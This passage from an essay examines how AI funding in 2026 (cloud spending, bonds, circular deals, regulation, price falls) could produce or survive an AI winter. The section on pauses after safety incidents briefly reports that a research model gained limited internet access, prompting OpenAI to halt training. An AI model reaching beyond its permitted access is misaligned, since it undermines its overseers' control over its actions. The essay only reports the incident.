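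The clearest sign that today's methods had reached a ceiling would be several large companies using far more computing power than in 2026 and getting little improvement. One disappointing model would not be enough evidence, as the summer of 2025 showed. Neither would a slowdown that began after companies had lost their funding or governments had restricted training, because AI companies could blame the interruption rather than their methods.

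## Whether today's funding could be cut off

If funding shocks caused the winters, the present boom could end while AI's methods are still improving. In the 1970s ARPA paid for most American AI research, so it could redirect the field. No funder has that power in 2026, but a handful of very large companies supply much of the money and are borrowing more of it. Some suppliers to AI developers also invest in them.

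### Who pays for AI now

Data centres take most of the money. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the largest cloud companies' capital spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. FactSet (2026) expected a little less, over $690 billion for the fiscal year, from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, but AI is the main reason it has grown so fast.

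AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also get money from customers, shareholders and lenders. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its revenue for the three months to September was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier. Most of that came from customers who pay by the amount of data the models process, and a smaller share came from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

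The table compares this with the funding of the two earlier booms, in the dollars of the time.

| | About 1970 | About 1985 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funders | ARPA | DARPA, other federal agencies, companies trying expert systems | Cloud companies, shareholders, lenders, customers |
| Scale | $8.2 million in DARPA's AI budget (1971) | $94 million of federal AI research, without Strategic Computing | $777 billion of capital spending by cloud companies |
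| Revenue from users | Almost none | $74 million for expert systems; $200 million for Lisp machines (1986) | $17 billion in one quarter at Anthropic alone |
| Borrowing | Almost none | Probably little | Over $305 billion of bonds from the largest cloud companies |
| Dependence | One agency | DARPA, for the leading laboratories and many buyers of Lisp machines | Five cloud companies and a few chip makers |

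Revenue from users is the biggest difference between today's boom and the earlier ones. A laboratory that lost its ARPA contract had almost nothing to sell, whereas Anthropic's customers would still need its models if its investors lost interest. But some of those customers may be start-ups spending investors' money, much as some buyers of Lisp machines were spending DARPA's. And because most of the revenue depends on how much customers use the models, it could fall quickly in a recession.

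AI funding still depends on a few organisations. S&P Global (2026) reports that analysts expect the five cloud companies to account for 52% of all capital spending by companies in the S&P 500 share index by 2028, up from 13% in 2020 and 30% in 2025. Funders do not always decide independently. In the 1980s, the governments that funded reasoning computers copied one another. Today's five companies compete for the same customers and answer to many of the same shareholders, so they could easily cut back together, and having five funders would then be little safer than having one.

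### Borrowing and circular finance

Until recently the cloud companies could pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses produced. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. At those rates, a company that spends half its cash flow on data centres will be spending all of it in just over two years. Epoch expected the five companies' combined capital spending to overtake their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft was not expected to reach it until 2028.

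All five remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. A company can report healthy profits while it runs short of cash. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026 from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%, according to The Next Web (2026).

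Companies have filled the gap by borrowing and selling shares. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If they spent all of that on data centres and equipment, the bonds would cover about two-fifths of the year's spending on them. The Bank also estimates that the companies' debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees total a little over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The companies could have to pay that amount, but they are likely to lose far less.

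In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank called AI's financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's share sale is an example of circular financing. Alongside $93.5 billion of shares for the public, Anthropic (2026) sold $26 billion of shares to Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC, which make chips or rent out computing power. Anthropic will spend much of its money on chips and computing power, so part of the $26 billion will return to these companies as sales. Higher sales raise their share prices and make it easier for them to invest in more customers. If Anthropic bought less, their sales and share prices would fall, and investing in customers would become harder. Still, these suppliers provided only about a fifth of the money raised in the sale.

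Suppliers also guarantee debts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a company that investors set up to borrow $34.5 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments will repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, must cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The lenders charge 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not guarantee.

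The guarantee makes the loan safer but ties the companies more closely together. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would lose a large source of sales and owe the lenders money at the same time. Broadcom could sell the chips, but likely at a low price, since other AI companies would probably have spare chips too. Google's position is even more complicated, because it supplies Anthropic with chips, owns some of its shares, guarantees rent on its data centres and competes with it.

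Epoch concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit AI's growth in the near term. Lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a building programme that Anthropic had announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and they accepted some of the risk without a guarantee. This is good evidence of how lenders behave in a boom but weaker evidence of how long the boom will last, because US federal spending on AI also rose every year from 1984 to 1988, just before DARPA's cuts. Investors have already become a little more cautious. Anthropic's share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and OpenAI has reduced its target to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

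### Congress, regulators and the Pentagon

The Mansfield Amendment affected AI because Congress controlled ARPA's budget, but Congress doesn't control Microsoft's. It can still pass laws that make AI more expensive to build or harder to sell, and the Democrats, who won both houses in November 2026, take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). The newsletter Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though President Trump would have to sign it (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, November 2026).

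A law that doesn't mention AI can still destroy the market for an AI product. Tax reform, for example, made Applied Expert Systems' financial-planning program useless to its main customer. But AI products now sell in so many industries that one law would be unlikely to affect them all.

The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models. The investigation resembles the paperwork that ARPA's managers faced after 1969, which slowed research money more than it reduced it. It has not deterred investors so far, since Anthropic completed its share sale about a month after the commission confirmed the subpoenas.

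Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test of how much has changed since 1970. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Particle News reported around the beginning of June that the Pentagon had ended its contracts with the company. Losing the Pentagon's money would have been close to fatal for an AI laboratory in 1970, but Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the following quarter.

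The designation could still do more damage, for example if military contractors drop Anthropic's models to protect their own business. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, days before the quarter ended, so the accounts reflect little of the ruling's effect.

The Lighthill report has no exact counterpart today, because no single council decides whether AI gets money. But investors, like the officials Martin Lam described, can adopt a confident opinion as their shared judgement. The Bank of England reports that since July there have been "repeated swings in investors' expectations" about AI companies' future earnings. A persuasive critic could set off another swing, and the news would spread through share prices much faster than Lighthill's report circulated in Whitehall.

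### Pauses after safety incidents

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had also paused some of its reinforcement learning in August. Unlike in a funding shock, the company still had money when it interrupted this research.

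A company that paused training for a long time could face a funding shock, because it would still owe rent on its data centres and payments for its chips while competitors released better models. If a government stopped every leading American company at once, none would fall behind the others, but foreign developers could catch up. A company that kept training but judged its best models too dangerous to release would have the same problem as one that paused. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to keep future models for internal use, according to Axios (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, November 2026).

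### Interest rates

The automatic budget cuts of 1986 hurt Strategic Computing for reasons unrelated to AI. A rise in interest rates or a shortage of credit could hurt AI funding in the same way now, and this is the closest of the present-day parallels. The Bank of England says that conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices and interest rates, and that government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. AI companies' own demand for capital may also be helping to push rates up.

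Slightly higher rates would hardly matter to the cloud companies. One extra percentage point on $305 billion of bonds would cost about $3 billion a year, less than half a percent of their capital spending. Smaller firms are less able to absorb an increase. TeraWulf, which is building a data centre for Anthropic's use, already pays 7.75% on $3.2 billion of debt even with Google's support. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to renew or extend loans at any reasonable rate, as they tend to do in a financial crisis. DARPA still had a budget in 1986, though Congress reduced it, but bond investors have no obligation to lend anything next year.

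### Cheap models in place of cheap workstations

Symbolics lost its customers to general-purpose workstations that did nearly the same job for much less. The price of AI is falling faster than the price of a Lisp machine ever did. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests fell 13-fold a year. The cost falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, but less than fivefold a year two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

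At that rate, a company selling a fixed level of ability would need customers to use 13 times as much of it each year as the year before to keep its revenue steady. Few uses can grow that fast for long, so developers depend on selling abilities that nobody else has yet.

Companies that sell AI models have little time before competitors catch up. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares these open models with the best closed models that companies sell. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a leading closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have better models that they have not released, so their lead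 in research could be larger, but customers cannot buy those models.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that good, cheap open models will make AI a commodity and ruin the leading developers' profit margins. It reports that Fireworks, which runs such models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day by August, twice the volume OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on a standard index, at 60% of the price. It adds that Washington had recently debated banning open weights and decided against it. A ban would have protected the leading American companies from some of this competition.

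Anthropic's accounts show some pressure on prices, but not a collapse. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Symbolics, by contrast, was losing product revenue within a year of its peak.

The comparison with workstations fails in two ways. The leading AI companies sell cheaper models themselves, as OpenAI does with Luna, but Symbolics had no cheap workstation to offer. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models are therefore a smaller threat than they seem. Open models also run in the same kind of data centre as closed ones, so a customer who moves from Claude to Kimi may keep renting the same chips, whereas a customer who bought a Sun had no use for a Symbolics machine.

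A price war would therefore hurt Anthropic and OpenAI first, and eventually the owners of data centres, since the two companies are among their largest customers. The economist Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies have been willing to lose money, so some of the fall in prices could be a subsidy from investors that ends when their funding does.

### A spending freeze, worked through

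The computing power used to train a model grows for two reasons: companies spend more, and each dollar buys more computation. The two multiply, so

growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar has therefore grown about 1.43-fold a year (5 divided by 3.5). Epoch's separate estimate for AI chips, which covers only the period since 2023, is 1.49. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied effects add up, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in computation.

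The table sets the size of today's largest training runs at 1. Its first row continues the fivefold trend, and the other three rows use the 1.49 figure for cheaper computation.

| Spending on training | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 3.5-fold a year | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Stops rising | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Halves once, then stays level | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
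| Halves every year | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If spending stopped rising, cheaper chips would still let training runs grow by nearly half each year, but they would take 1.7 years to double instead of about five months. After three years, the largest run would be less than a thirtieth of the size the recent trend implies. If spending halved once and then held steady, training runs would return to their present size in 1.7 years. Only repeated cuts would keep them below that size.

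Models could still improve faster than these numbers imply, because researchers would keep finding better data and training methods. But they test those methods on the same kinds of chips, so that research would probably slow too.

The world's stock of AI computing power would keep growing even after a deep cut in spending on chips. The computing power that companies buy has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so all the chips in use add up to only about 1.7 times the last year's purchases. If companies halved their spending, they would still buy about three-quarters as much computing power as in the previous year, because each dollar would buy about 1.5 times as much. That would raise the total by about 45%, ignoring chips that wear out. If spending stayed level, the total would rise by almost 90%.

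Spending could freeze without a crash. Forecasts shown by Vanguard put the cloud companies' capital spending at $1.1 trillion in 2027 and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion from then until 2030. Analysts have been too cautious before, and The Next Web notes that their forecast for 2026 rose from $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July. Even with a fixed budget, a developer could also give training a larger share for a while. But if the forecasts through 2030 are right, the second row of the table is closer than the first to what analysts expect.

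### Investors' losses and research

A fall in share prices doesn't take money from a company that has already sold its shares. If Anthropic's value halved, its shareholders would lose about $750 billion on paper, but the company would keep the $91.6 billion it received from the public offering. It would have more trouble raising another $90 billion, though, and staff who own shares might be less inclined to stay.

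Anthropic's customers already pay for most of what it does. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, but that included $2 billion of accounting charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, after paying for its research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter. On these figures, if Anthropic lost access to investors, it could continue at roughly its present size for as long as its customers stayed.

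Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and the November sales added almost $118 billion before fees. Together these are less than a third of the commitments, so the company is counting on rapid growth, more outside money or both. Symbolics also committed to future spending during a boom, when it signed long leases for offices it turned out not to need.

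Anthropic could escape some of these commitments. Its contract to rent computing power from SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic could use that clause if it needed to save money, and SpaceX could use it to take the computers back for its own use.

A developer short of money could also move chips from research to serving customers, who bring in revenue straight away. This might save the company but slow its research. Investors' losses could therefore slow research even if no developer went bankrupt.

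### What a crash would leave behind

There is a good case that most of the industry would survive a crash. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, but only $0.9 billion a year to run. If its owner went bankrupt, creditors would have strong reason to sell it to someone who would keep it running. A buyer who paid a tenth of the original price could rent out the computers very cheaply and still make money, which would help researchers still working after the crash. They would have plenty of computers to rent, because Epoch thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

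People would also probably keep using AI, as companies kept using expert systems after the firms that sold them collapsed. Demand has recently exceeded supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company had too few servers. In the third quarter, Anthropic was still paying a premium to get computing power at short notice.

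Chips stay useful for a much shorter time than buildings. At Epoch's rate of improvement, a chip bought in five years will do about seven times as much computation as one bought today for the same price. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach worries that falling prices will make existing chips obsolete sooner than companies' accounts assume. Dubach relied on an estimate that the cost of running models was falling 50- to 200-fold a year, but Roodman and Bye later found a 13-fold annual fall.

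Even the lower figure implies that chips lose value quickly. Suppose better chips account for a factor of 1.49 in the 13-fold fall, and better models and software for the remaining factor of 8.7. Each year, an old chip can then produce 8.7 times as many answers of a given quality as the year before, because it can run the new models and software. But each answer sells for a thirteenth as much, so the chip's earnings fall by about a third a year, to 14% of the original amount after five years. Owners can earn more than this by running newer models that command higher prices, or while chips are scarce, though a crash would end the scarcity.

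Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt data centre, so most of the investment goes into the part that ages fastest. At TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site, the first lease on the buildings runs for ten years but Anthropic's chip leases last five, so somebody will have to pay for a second set of chips halfway through the building lease.

The largest training runs would suffer most, since they need far more computing power every year, beyond what already exists. Epoch estimates that the largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta plans one more than twice as large by January 2028. Owners would probably finish data centres that were nearly complete, so a crash might not affect the largest training runs for a year or more. Data centres of a gigawatt or more take about two years to build, so developers would have to wait that long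 for new ones after funding returned.
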